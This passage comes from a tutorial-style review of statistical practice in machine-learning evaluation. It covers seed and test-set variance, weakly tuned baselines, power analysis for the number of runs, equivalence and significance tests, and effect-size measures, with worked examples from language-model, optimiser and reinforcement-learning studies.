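Bouthillier and colleagues exclude ready-made models, such as those companies sell through an online interface, because, they argue, only the test data can vary. But much more can vary with language models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small models on mathematics problems without retraining them. One test, AIME'24, has 30 questions from an American school competition, so each question is worth 3.3 points. A new seed changes only which words the program draws from the model's probabilities. Over ten runs with different seeds, the popular model R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

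Ten runs on the same 30 questions all share the error that comes from the choice of questions. At a success rate of 28.7%, new questions and new random draws together would give a standard deviation of about 8.3 points. The draws account for 4.8 points, so the questions account for about 6.7, and ρ is roughly 0.66. Ten runs therefore give as much information as about 1.4 independent tests, and adding runs can't raise that above 1.5. More runs can establish how well a model does on AIME'24, but measuring how well it does at competition mathematics requires more questions. Some of the error from the choice of questions cancels when two models answer the same ones.

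Decoding settings had large effects too. Temperature controls how readily the model picks less probable words, and changing it from 0 to 1 moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes the least probable words, moved it by up to 8. Models trained to follow instructions did worse without the prompt format from their training, and a low limit on output length cut off long solutions before they reached an answer.

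The evidence on hardware and grading software is weaker. One model's average on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. If each average came from ten runs with a standard deviation of five points, the highest and lowest would differ by almost four points by chance, so hardware probably explains only part of the gap. S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, while R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both. Each score is an average of only three runs, so the 4.5-point difference for S1.1-7B could easily be chance.

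Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable word, does not remove the variation. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an unchanged model the same 200 mathematics problems twice. Sixteen answers switched between right and wrong when the server handled 64 requests at a time, and four did when it handled one at a time. In an earlier comparison of this kind, the model seemed to have learned six problems and forgotten nine, although nobody had trained it in between.

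Xu and colleagues found that training seeds mattered as well. For one method of training a model on its own answers, the number of problems forgotten for each problem learned ranged from 0.55 to 1.53, depending on the seed. A researcher who used only one seed might therefore have concluded either that the method did more good than harm or that it did more harm than good. A fixed limit on answer length also made their most effective training method look like the most destructive one.

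### Weakly tuned baselines

A hyperparameter search can create a gain that has nothing to do with the new method. In the earlier example, researchers tried forty learning rates for method A and took B's from an old paper. Suppose the methods are equally good and scores vary across learning rates with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The best of forty random settings will score about 2.2 points above the average setting. If B's old learning rate is average for the new task, A will appear to lead by about 2.2 points. Running more seeds would only confirm the lead, because A's learning rate really is better.

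Melis and colleagues showed how such gaps had built up in language modelling. They compared the LSTM, a network design from the 1990s, with two newer designs, the Recurrent Highway Network and one found by computer search (NAS). They used an automatic tuner to choose the learning rate and several other settings for each design. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on a standard collection of text for networks of 24 to 28 million parameters.

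| Network | Earlier published score | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Melis and colleagues regarded a gap of 1.0 as larger than the noise, so the LSTM's lead over NAS is small but probably real. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but they thought it more likely that the inventors of the Recurrent Highway Network had already tuned their own design well, which left less room for improvement.

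Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, reached a similar conclusion about generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images that a second network classifies as real. They tried 100 random settings for each method on each of four image collections, then reran the best setting with 50 seeds. They concluded that most methods reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that a worse method can beat a better one if it gets much more tuning. They also found no evidence that any method consistently beat a version from 2014.

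Their own results are less even than that. WGAN did better than the 2014 version on three datasets and about equally well on the fourth. On photographs of faces it scored 41.3 against 55.0, where lower is better, with standard deviations of 2 to 3. All 50 reruns of a method used the settings from one search, so those standard deviations exclude variation from the search itself.

The problem has persisted in the training of large language models. An optimiser is the rule that turns each batch of training data into changes to the network's weights, and AdamW has long been the standard one. Many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that several of these papers had used an old recipe for AdamW. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing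 only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the papers claimed for their new optimisers.

Wen and colleagues then tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any change that clearly lowered the loss (the model's prediction error), until no further change did. They measured speed by how much more training text AdamW needed to reach the same loss. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the average score on ten benchmarks was 67.15 with AdamW and 66.98 with Muon, one of the strongest alternatives. The earlier claim closest to these results was a speedup of 1.4 times, from one of the few papers that had tuned AdamW separately.

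The results of re-tests also depend on tuning. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage shrinks with size. They tuned each optimiser on a small model, then used mathematical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero) for larger models. Muon and two related optimisers remained about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers kept the same settings for larger models, the advantage quickly disappeared. Small tuning errors matter a great deal because a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated computation required.

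Wen and colleagues also predicted settings for their largest models from smaller ones, but they checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If their predictions were less accurate for Muon, the comparison would have favoured the baseline. The two studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of training data, so the disagreement is unresolved. Both estimated the advantage at well below a factor of two.

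Giving every method the same hyperparameters is unfair because the best values can differ between methods. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the best weight decay was about 0.1 for the AdamW optimiser and 0.6 for Lion. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, warns that a new optimiser may do badly with settings chosen for AdamW. It recommends equal tuning budgets instead, and lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should tune.

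Evaluation settings can be just as unequal. Hochlehnert and colleagues compiled the methods behind published scores for reasoning models and found temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and between 1 and 64 answers per question. They then retested the models under common conditions, with temperature and top-p tuned for each model. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% from reinforcement learning. In the retest on AIME'24, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, against 28.7% for R1-Distill-1.5B, the model they started from. None of the gains was statistically significant.

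Some gains survived. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, reached 37.0%, and reinforcement learning clearly improved several models with no earlier training in reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reliable recipes for reinforcement learning are still lacking. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because all ten evaluation runs of each model shared one training run, which makes the results stronger evidence about the released models than about the methods that produced them.

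### Reporting performance against tuning budget

Instead of arguing over the right amount of tuning, researchers can show how the comparison changes with it. Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose a curve that gives the expected score of the best setting after n trials. It needs no new experiments if the search chose its settings at random. For each observed score v, let P(V ≤ v) be the share of trials that scored v or less, and P(V < v) the share that scored less. The expected best score after n trials is the sum over all observed scores of

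v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The bracket is the probability that v is the highest of n random draws. If four trials gave accuracies of 70, 74, 78 and 80, the expected score with a budget of one trial is their average, 75.5. With two trials, the probability that the best is 80 is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, and the average of the four possible best scores, weighted by their probabilities, is 77.6. Readers of a paper that reported only the 80 would not know how many trials they needed to get near it.

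Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression with a neural network on a sentiment task, using 50 trials each. Logistic regression was better for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network was better after that. Researchers with different budgets could reach opposite conclusions about the same methods and both be right for the budgets they used. In another example, the best of three ways to represent words changed as the budget grew from under two hours to ten days.

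Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. The bias arises because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, which wastes part of the budget. In the four-trial example above, averaging the best score over the six pairs of different trials gives 78.3 instead of 77.6. The bias is largest when n is close to the total number of trials, so the left part of the curve is more reliable than the right.

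The curve also depends on the range of settings searched. A researcher who knows where A's good settings lie can give A a narrow range around them and B a wide one, and A will look better at small budgets. Readers need to see the ranges as well as the curve.

### Signs of these problems in a paper

When a results table reports a ± over several seeds on one standard test set, the runs usually all share one data split. The ± then leaves out variation from the choice of test examples. If the paper gives the test set's size, a reader can estimate that variation with the square-root formula above and compare it with the claimed gain.

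If a paper lists only its final hyperparameters, readers can't judge how thoroughly the baseline was tuned. *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* (2025) does better by listing the trials in each search, with their losses, in its appendix. For example, Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, reached a loss of 4.564 at one setting and 3.196 at another. The paper also reports that three of the competing optimisers required too much compute to search thoroughly. When a paper gives the search range, readers should check whether the baseline's best value lies at the edge, because a wider search might then have found a better one.

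Copied baseline scores often have a citation beside them, or lack a ± when the new method has one. They reflect the tuning, code and evaluation settings of the older paper. A copied score's age alone is reason for caution. In 2017, a researcher who copied the 2014 score for a large LSTM would have given the baseline a perplexity of 78.4, about 20 points worse than the same kind of network achieved that year after careful tuning.

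## Deciding how many runs to make

Many researchers make three or five runs out of habit. They can instead use a power analysis to calculate the number from the smallest difference worth detecting, the spread of scores between runs, and the risk of error they will accept.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a significant result when the methods are equally good, and a false negative is a nonsignificant result when one is better. The significance threshold sets the false-positive rate, usually at 5%. The false-negative rate is 100% minus the power, so the common target of 80% power means missing a real difference one time in five.

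Colas and colleagues compared "Algo1" and "Algo2", two labels for the same DDPG program, and got a convincing false positive. With five seeds each, the bootstrap interval for the difference in return ran from 259 to 1,564 points, although the true difference was zero. More runs would have made such false gaps smaller. With 50 seeds, a typical one would be about a third of the size it is with five. False positives would not have become rarer, because the 5% threshold allows them in about one in twenty comparisons of equal methods.

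With too few runs, significant results also tend to exaggerate real differences. If A and B have five runs each and standard deviations of 1.0, their averages must differ by about 1.5 points to reach significance. If A is truly 0.8 points better, any significant result in its favour will overstate the advantage by 80% or more.

### From a difference to a number of runs

If both methods' scores have a standard deviation of σ and the researchers make n runs of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). In a two-sided test, which counts a difference in either direction, the observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

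A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would give only 50% power, because the observed difference falls below the true one half the time. Raising the power to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.80 in all. The smallest difference worth detecting, Δ, must therefore equal 2.80 × σ√(2/n). If d stands for Δ/σ, the difference measured in standard deviations, the number of runs per method is

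n ≈ 15.7/d²

This approximation treats σ as known. A t-test estimates σ from the runs, which slightly raises the required number of runs, to about 17 per method for d = 1 and 64 for d = 0.5. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. Detecting a true advantage of 0.8 points for A over B would take about 26 runs per method, and 0.4 points would take about 100 per method.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) estimated power by simulating thousands of comparisons. The table gives the results for Welch's t-test with normally distributed scores.

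| Runs per method | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | nearly 100% |

Five runs per method can thus reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more. Few published improvements are likely to be that large. For example, the typical gap between records in Bouthillier and colleagues' study corresponds to a d of about 1. Five runs per method would miss nearly three-quarters of differences that size.

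The results change little when scores are not normally distributed. With 20 runs and d = 1, power stayed between 86% and 88% for skewed scores, for scores with two peaks, and for real scores from two reinforcement learning algorithms that the researchers had run 192 times each. In their guidelines, the researchers advise about 100 runs for d = 0.5, more than the calculated 64, probably because they simulated 50 runs (69% power) and 100 runs (94%) but nothing in between.

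The choice of measure can matter as much as the budget. In the grid-world experiments described earlier, Reveron-Fonseca calculated that detecting a 10-point gap in final success would take 11 pairs of runs with matching seeds, while detecting the same size gap in the share of runs that passed a yes/no test of learning the task would take 93 pairs. The yes/no result was mostly noise, and replaying the same trained agents changed it for 8 of 30.

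### Estimating the spread from a pilot

Researchers usually estimate σ from a pilot study, which is a small number of preliminary runs. For example, Colas and colleagues (2018) compare two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. Five runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and p = 0.1. They calculated that five runs of each gave 49% power to detect a difference as large as the observed one, and that ten would give 81%. With ten runs of each, they found p = 0.0037.

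That plan was optimistic in two ways. It assumed a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would need about 13 runs. It also used the pilot gap of 1,382 as the difference to detect. That gap had a standard error of about 745, so the true difference could easily have been half as large, and detecting that would take about 47 runs of each version. It is safer to choose a difference that would matter in practice, such as a gain that justifies a slower method, and to use the pilot only to estimate σ.

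A small pilot can also give a poor estimate of σ. With five runs, the estimated standard deviation is about 6% too low on average, and an estimate 40% too low is not unusual. Colas and colleagues show that underestimating σ by 40% would lead a researcher to make 7 runs when 17 were necessary, leaving the real power slightly below 50%. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, but that is more than many researchers can make for the whole experiment.

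A precaution that takes less compute is to plan with an upper confidence limit for σ instead of the estimate. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found that this made planning too few runs much less common. For example, if five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 1.0, the 80% upper limit is 1.56. Detecting a one-point difference then requires about 39 runs of each method instead of 17.

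Researchers can also use the calculation to interpret a result they already have. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a five-seed test found no significant difference between a new method and its baselines in one noisy environment. In a simulation based on those seeds, the test had only 33% power even when the baselines' worst-case results were 1.5 times the new method's. Power rose to 69% with ten seeds and 84% with fifteen. A fifteen-seed test then gave p-values below 0.002 against every baseline. Adding runs and testing again after a disappointing result raises the false-positive rate, but one extra test can at most double it, which is too little to explain p-values this small.

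### Showing that two methods are equally good

Many papers claim that a new method matches the baseline with fewer resources. An equivalence test can support that claim, but a nonsignificant difference doesn't. Researchers choose in advance a margin within which differences don't matter, and conclude that the methods are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter.

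Equivalence tests need more runs than most authors expect. Knopov had earlier compared two training methods with two runs each, using AUROC, a measure of how well a detector separates two kinds of input (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation). The averages were within 0.006 of each other, but a test with a margin of 0.01 failed to show equivalence (p = 0.33). Knopov and Shvai later calculated that, with two runs per method, the test had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. An 80% chance would take 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

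### Choosing a test for a few runs

The sample-size formula assumes that the test's actual false-positive rate is 5%. In 2019, Colas and colleagues checked this by simulating two methods with the same average or median and counting how often each test found a difference. Besides Welch's t-test and the bootstrap, they tried the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores, and the permutation test, which shuffles the method labels to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one.

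| Test | When false positives exceeded 5% | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Up to about 10% with skewed scores, at any number of runs; slightly above 5% with two-peaked scores and fewer than 10 runs | Use by default |
| Mann–Whitney | Above 10% for two-peaked scores with unequal spreads, at any number of runs; worse with more runs if only one method's scores are skewed | Check assumptions first |
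| Permutation | High with fewer than 5 runs | Use at least 10 runs |
| Bootstrap | Very high unless there were more than 40 runs | Use at least 50 runs |

Colas and colleagues advise researchers who are unsure how their scores are distributed to use a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05. This raises the constant in the sample-size formula from 15.7 to 23.4, which means about 50% more runs.

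The bootstrap does badly with few runs because it can only reuse the scores it has. With two runs per method, the 95% interval excludes zero whenever both runs of one method beat both runs of the other, which happens one time in three if the methods are equal. With five runs, resampling makes the standard error about 11% too small, and the bootstrap, unlike a t-test, doesn't allow for uncertainty in the estimated spread. Together, these problems make the interval only about three-quarters as wide as it should be, which implies a false-positive rate of about 12%. The bootstrap also seems powerful in the simulations because a test that reports differences too readily will detect more of the real ones. With five runs and d = 1, it detected the difference 46% of the time, compared with 27% for Welch's test.

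Krishnamachari recommends rank tests such as Mann–Whitney as the default for computing research, since its data often contain extreme values. A rank test checks whether runs of one method tend to beat runs of the other, which can be true even when the medians are equal. Most papers instead claim a higher average, and Welch's test matches that claim better.

Rank tests also have a high minimum p-value when there are few runs. Three runs of each method can be ranked in 20 orders, so a two-sided Mann–Whitney test can't give a p-value below 0.1. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar limit for its three pairs of runs with matching seeds. A sign test, which counts only which method won each pair, can't give a p-value below 0.25, however large the effect.

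### When test questions are the sample

Researchers comparing finished language models often cannot repeat the training runs, so their sample is the set of test questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats these questions as random draws from a much larger set of possible questions. The square-root formula used earlier for test sets then gives the standard error of a score. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

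If two models answer the same questions, researchers should analyse the difference on each question. Suppose model A scores 84% and model B 80% on the same 500 questions. Treating the two scores as independent gives a difference of 4 points with an interval from −0.8 to 8.8. If A alone was right on 40 questions and B alone on 20, the standard error of the paired difference is 1.5 points instead of 2.4, and the interval runs from 1.0 to 7.0. The paired analysis requires no extra runs, but readers can do it only if the paper reports results for each question or the correlation between the models' scores.

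Miller adapts the sample-size formula to paired questions. In one example with plausible figures, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes about 969 questions. Asking each question several times helps if the answers vary. With 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6, because the questions themselves are a random sample.

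Questions that share a source add less information than independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The same adjustment nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages.

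The loss depends on the number of questions per source, m, and the correlation between questions from the same source, ρ. This correlation multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and the same effect limits repeated runs that share a hyperparameter search. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school mathematics problem. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points for 100 problems from 10 templates. With the estimated ρ of 0.74, the 100 problems from 10 templates are equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

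Earlier results can serve as a pilot study for such planning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu used ten randomly chosen public submissions to predict how the spread would change if an evaluation drew 40 tasks from fewer projects. When the tasks came from two or more projects, the predictions were within 3% of the typical result for 119 other submissions. Individual submissions varied considerably, so the predictions are a guide only to a typical system.

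Very small tests need a different interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. Both the usual interval and the bootstrap interval also shrink to zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the usual formula gives 100% ± 0, while the Wilson interval, an alternative for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which gives almost the same range here. They accept the usual formula for tests with thousands of questions, so they disagree with Miller mainly about small tests.

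### When researchers can afford only one training run

A laboratory that spends months training a large model can't train it 17 times, which is a fair objection to power analysis. But results would still vary between runs, so the laboratory is limited in what it can claim.

A laboratory can measure a finished model's performance precisely if it uses enough questions and repeated answers. That is enough to choose between two finished models, but not to claim that one training method is better, because a larger test doesn't reduce the variation that comes from training. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiments, evaluating each trained agent three times instead of once reduced the number of paired seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36.

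Treating test questions as if they were training runs can greatly exaggerate the precision of a comparison between methods. In *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), the smallest detectable difference between two trained models was about 12 points with 128 test tasks. Pooling the tasks from three seeds would seem to lower this to 7 points, but with the three pairs of training runs as the sample, it was between 8 and 36 points, depending on the comparison. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors with three seeds per condition, the smallest detectable difference rose only from 0.9 to 1.5 points when seeds instead of videos were the sample.

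Researchers can partly check whether a lead is noise by comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. If the score swings by two points between neighbouring checkpoints late in training, a two-point lead at the final checkpoint is weak evidence. Steady scores are less informative than they look, because the checkpoints all share the same starting weights and data order, so they can't be used to tell what score a run with another seed would have reached.

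Most laboratories can afford to estimate σ directly only on smaller models. If σ is known from elsewhere, the sample-size formula works even for n = 1 and gives a detectable effect of d ≈ 4. Suppose repeated runs of a small model have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. One run of each method at full size could then detect a difference of about 2 points with 80% power, provided that the large model's scores vary as much as the small one's.

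That condition is hard to check. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the larger models varied less between seeds than the smaller ones. A few small-model runs are also unlikely to reveal a rare training failure. Repeated small runs can show which method is better at that size, but the result may not hold for larger models. Researchers dispute, for example, whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. A laboratory with one large run of each method can therefore say with confidence which trained model is better, but its claim about the methods depends on an estimate of σ from other models.

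## Measuring the size of a difference on one task

A significance test on two sets of scores can't show how large the difference between their averages is, because the p-value depends on the number of runs as well as on the size of the difference. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives an example with means of 10 and 12 and standard deviations of 5. The p-value is 0.65 with 3 measurements in each group and 0.000001 with 300, although the difference is 2 in both cases.

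### Sizes, p-values and intervals

Trivial differences are rarely statistically significant in comparisons of training runs, because detecting a gain of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% power would take about 6,300 runs per method. They easily become significant when the sample consists of test questions or computer files. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (2026) compared 11,918 programming notebooks that users had selected with 253,445 that they had not, and found a difference of 0.049 standard deviations. The samples are so large that the p-value is below one in a million. Yet if the scores are normally distributed, a random notebook from the higher group would score higher than a random one from the lower group only about 51% of the time.

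Readers tend to assume that a significant effect is a large one. Kühberger, Fritz and colleagues (2015), in *The significance fallacy in inferential statistics*, described two published experiments to psychology students, labelling the findings either significant or nonsignificant. The students guessed that the significant effects were large and the nonsignificant ones were close to zero. The label had little influence on their guesses about sample size, which affects significance just as much.

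Reporting only the size of a difference can mislead just as badly. If a researcher splits runs of the *same* method into two sets of five, the two means will differ by an average of 0.56 estimated standard deviations. With two sets of three, the average difference is 0.82. Psychologists would conventionally call these medium and large effects. An effect size should therefore be reported with an uncertainty interval.

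Researchers disagree about whether to keep reporting p-values. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend effect sizes with confidence intervals and advise against significance tests, because tests label results only as significant or not and people often misread them. Krishnamachari would keep the p-value as supporting evidence, after the raw, relative and standardised differences. For a single comparison the dispute matters little, because a 95% interval that excludes zero normally goes with a p-value below 0.05, and the interval also shows which effect sizes are compatible with the data. The best argument for keeping some form of test is that a rule fixed in advance stops researchers from calling every positive estimate an improvement.

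### Six measures

| Measure | Calculation | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | Mean of A minus mean of B | Keeps the units of the test, so readers can judge its practical value | Can't be compared between tests with different units |
| Percent difference | Raw difference divided by the mean of B | Familiar, and suits time, cost and memory | Depends on the baseline and on where the scale puts zero |
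| Cohen's d | Raw difference divided by the pooled standard deviation | Has no units | Depends on the spread of scores; too large on average in small samples |
| Hedges' g | d multiplied by a small-sample correction | Removes most of that bias | Still depends on the spread |
| Odds ratio | Odds of a correct answer with A divided by the odds with B | Suits right-or-wrong answers, even near 0% or 100% | Easily mistaken for a ratio of probabilities |
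| P(A>B) | Share of comparisons between a run of A and a run of B that A wins | Easy to explain, and extreme scores have little influence | Ignores the size of each win |

Percent differences cause the most trouble in machine learning because many scores have no natural zero. In Henderson et al.'s experiments, the OpenAI Baselines version of TRPO averaged −155 on HalfCheetah with a large policy network and 205 with the default one. The default network scored 360 points higher, but the percent difference relative to the large network is −232%. Accuracy has a natural zero, but the percent difference still depends on whether one counts correct answers or errors. If method A scores 81.2% and method B 80.4%, A gives 1.0% more correct answers and 4.1% fewer errors.

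The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4. Raising accuracy from 50% to 51% gives an odds ratio of 1.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% gives 2.02, because the second change halves the errors. A reader who takes 2.02 to mean "twice as likely to be right" will be badly wrong. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) instead uses Cohen's h, another effect size for proportions. It is the difference between the two values of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the proportion correct. For the same two changes, h is 0.02 and 0.08.

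The last measure needs a rule for ties. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) counts a tie as half a win, or as a full win when the aim is to show that A at least matches B.

For a single task, the raw difference is usually the most informative number. The standardised measures are most useful for comparing results between studies. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, values effect sizes mainly because researchers can use them to plan follow-up studies and combine results in a meta-analysis.

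### A worked example

Henderson and colleagues tested the original TRPO code on Hopper with several policy networks. It averaged 2,674 ± 227 points with two layers of 64 units and 3,110 ± 78 with three layers of 100, 50 and 25 units, where ± gives the standard error over five runs. The raw difference is 436 points, or 16% of the two-layer network's score, with a 95% interval from about −180 to 1,060 points.

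A reader can calculate the standardised measures from the same four numbers:

1. Multiply each standard error by √5 to recover the standard deviations, which are 508 and 174.
2. Pool them. With equal numbers of runs, the pooled standard deviation is √((508² + 174²)/2) = 380.
3. Divide the raw difference by the result: d = 436/380 = 1.15.
4. Correct for the small sample. The factor is J = 1 − 3/(4 × df − 1), where df is the total number of runs minus two. Here J = 1 − 3/31 = 0.90, so g = 1.04.
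5. Calculate the uncertainty. The variance of d is 1/5 + 1/5 + d²/(2 × 10) = 0.47. Multiplying by J² gives a variance of 0.38 for g, and a standard error of 0.62.
6. Go 1.96 standard errors to either side of g. The 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 2.25.

Steps 4 and 5 follow the formulas in *Peripheral Biomarkers of Anorexia Nervosa*, a medical meta-analysis. The correction is needed because d has an estimated standard deviation in its denominator. If a few runs lie close together by chance, the estimate is too small and d is too large. An overestimate of the same size lowers d by less, so d is too large on average without the correction. The correction factor is 0.80 for three runs per method, 0.90 for five and 0.98 for twenty.

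The estimate of 1.04 would be large in most fields, but the interval runs from a slight disadvantage to a gain of more than two standard deviations. The interval is only approximate with so few runs, and it is calculated as if the two sets of runs were independent, although Henderson and colleagues used the same five seeds for both networks.

If scores are normally distributed, d also gives the probability of improvement. The gap between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, so

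P(A>B) = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes in psychology, gives this formula along with a direct calculation that counts wins and needs no such assumption. For TRPO, d = 1.15 gives 79% and the corrected g = 1.04 gives 77%, with an interval from 45% to 94%. Researchers who have every score should count wins directly, particularly when a method's scores have two peaks.

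### Which standard deviation to divide by

The two networks in this example have very different standard deviations, which the pooled figure hides. Dividing the 436 points by the smaller network's standard deviation gives 0.86, and dividing by the larger network's gives 2.5. The data don't rule out either choice. The first compares the gain with the variation that users of the smaller network already face, and the second with the variation they would face after switching.

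In machine learning there are even more standard deviations to choose from, because scores vary across runs, test questions and datasets. The table shows how much d can differ for the same 0.8-point gain, using plausible standard deviations.

| Source of the standard deviation | Standard deviation in points | d |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with different seeds | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Runs of two very stable methods | 0.1 | 8 |
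| Right and wrong answers to single questions | 39 | 0.02 |
| Size of the gain on different datasets | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Users would get only 0.8 points more, even though a d of 8 looks like a breakthrough. P(A>B) has the same problem, since it would be almost 100%. Medicine and psychology largely avoid this because their standard deviation usually describes differences between people, which an experimenter can't remove. A machine-learning researcher can shrink the standard deviation by fixing a seed or averaging several answers, which raises d even though the method is no better.

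Language models can produce identical answers every time. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* points out that d and g are undefined or infinite when scores don't vary. Earlier researchers had met this problem when using language models to simulate people taking part in experiments. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) also ran such simulations and found that the sampling temperature was one of the main influences on the spread. An effect size from such a study therefore depends partly on the temperature used.

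Smaller differences in spread also affect d. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), models produced scores for men and women on emotionality, a personality trait, from 1 to 5. In English, the standard deviation within each sex was 0.195 for DeepSeek and 0.367 for HyperCLOVA X. A gap of 0.2 between the sexes would therefore give a d of 1.03 for DeepSeek and 0.54 for HyperCLOVA X. Because of this, the researchers also compared the raw differences, and the general pattern held.

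Dividing by a standard error instead of a standard deviation is a mistake that can greatly inflate d. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested how adding examples to a prompt affects a model's ability to sort 200 news articles by topic. One example raised a small Llama model's F1-score from 0.525 to 0.865, and they report a d of 10.98. That value implies a divisor of 0.031, which is about the standard error of a score on 200 articles. Dividing by the standard deviation across single articles, roughly 0.43, would give a d of about 0.8. The improvement is large either way, but a d calculated with the standard error grows with the size of the test, as statistical significance does.

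For paired runs, *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* describes a version of d, often written d_z, that divides by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. Suppose A and B share seeds and data splits, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.63 points, compared with 1.0 for the scores, so the 0.8-point gain has a d_z of 1.26 instead of a d of 0.8. The smaller standard deviation is the right one for testing whether A is better, but for describing the size of the gain, the ordinary d is easier to compare with results from unpaired experiments. A paper should give the raw difference and both standard deviations, and state what varied between the scores, so that readers can calculate either version.

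### Effect sizes over test tasks

*Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (Miranda, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few machine-learning papers to build a comparison around Cohen's d. It compares two methods for few-shot learning, in which a model learns to classify images from a handful of examples. One method, pre-training, trains a network on all the available data and then refits only its last layer for each new task. The other, MAML, trains a network on many small tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones. Many researchers believed that pre-training was simply better.

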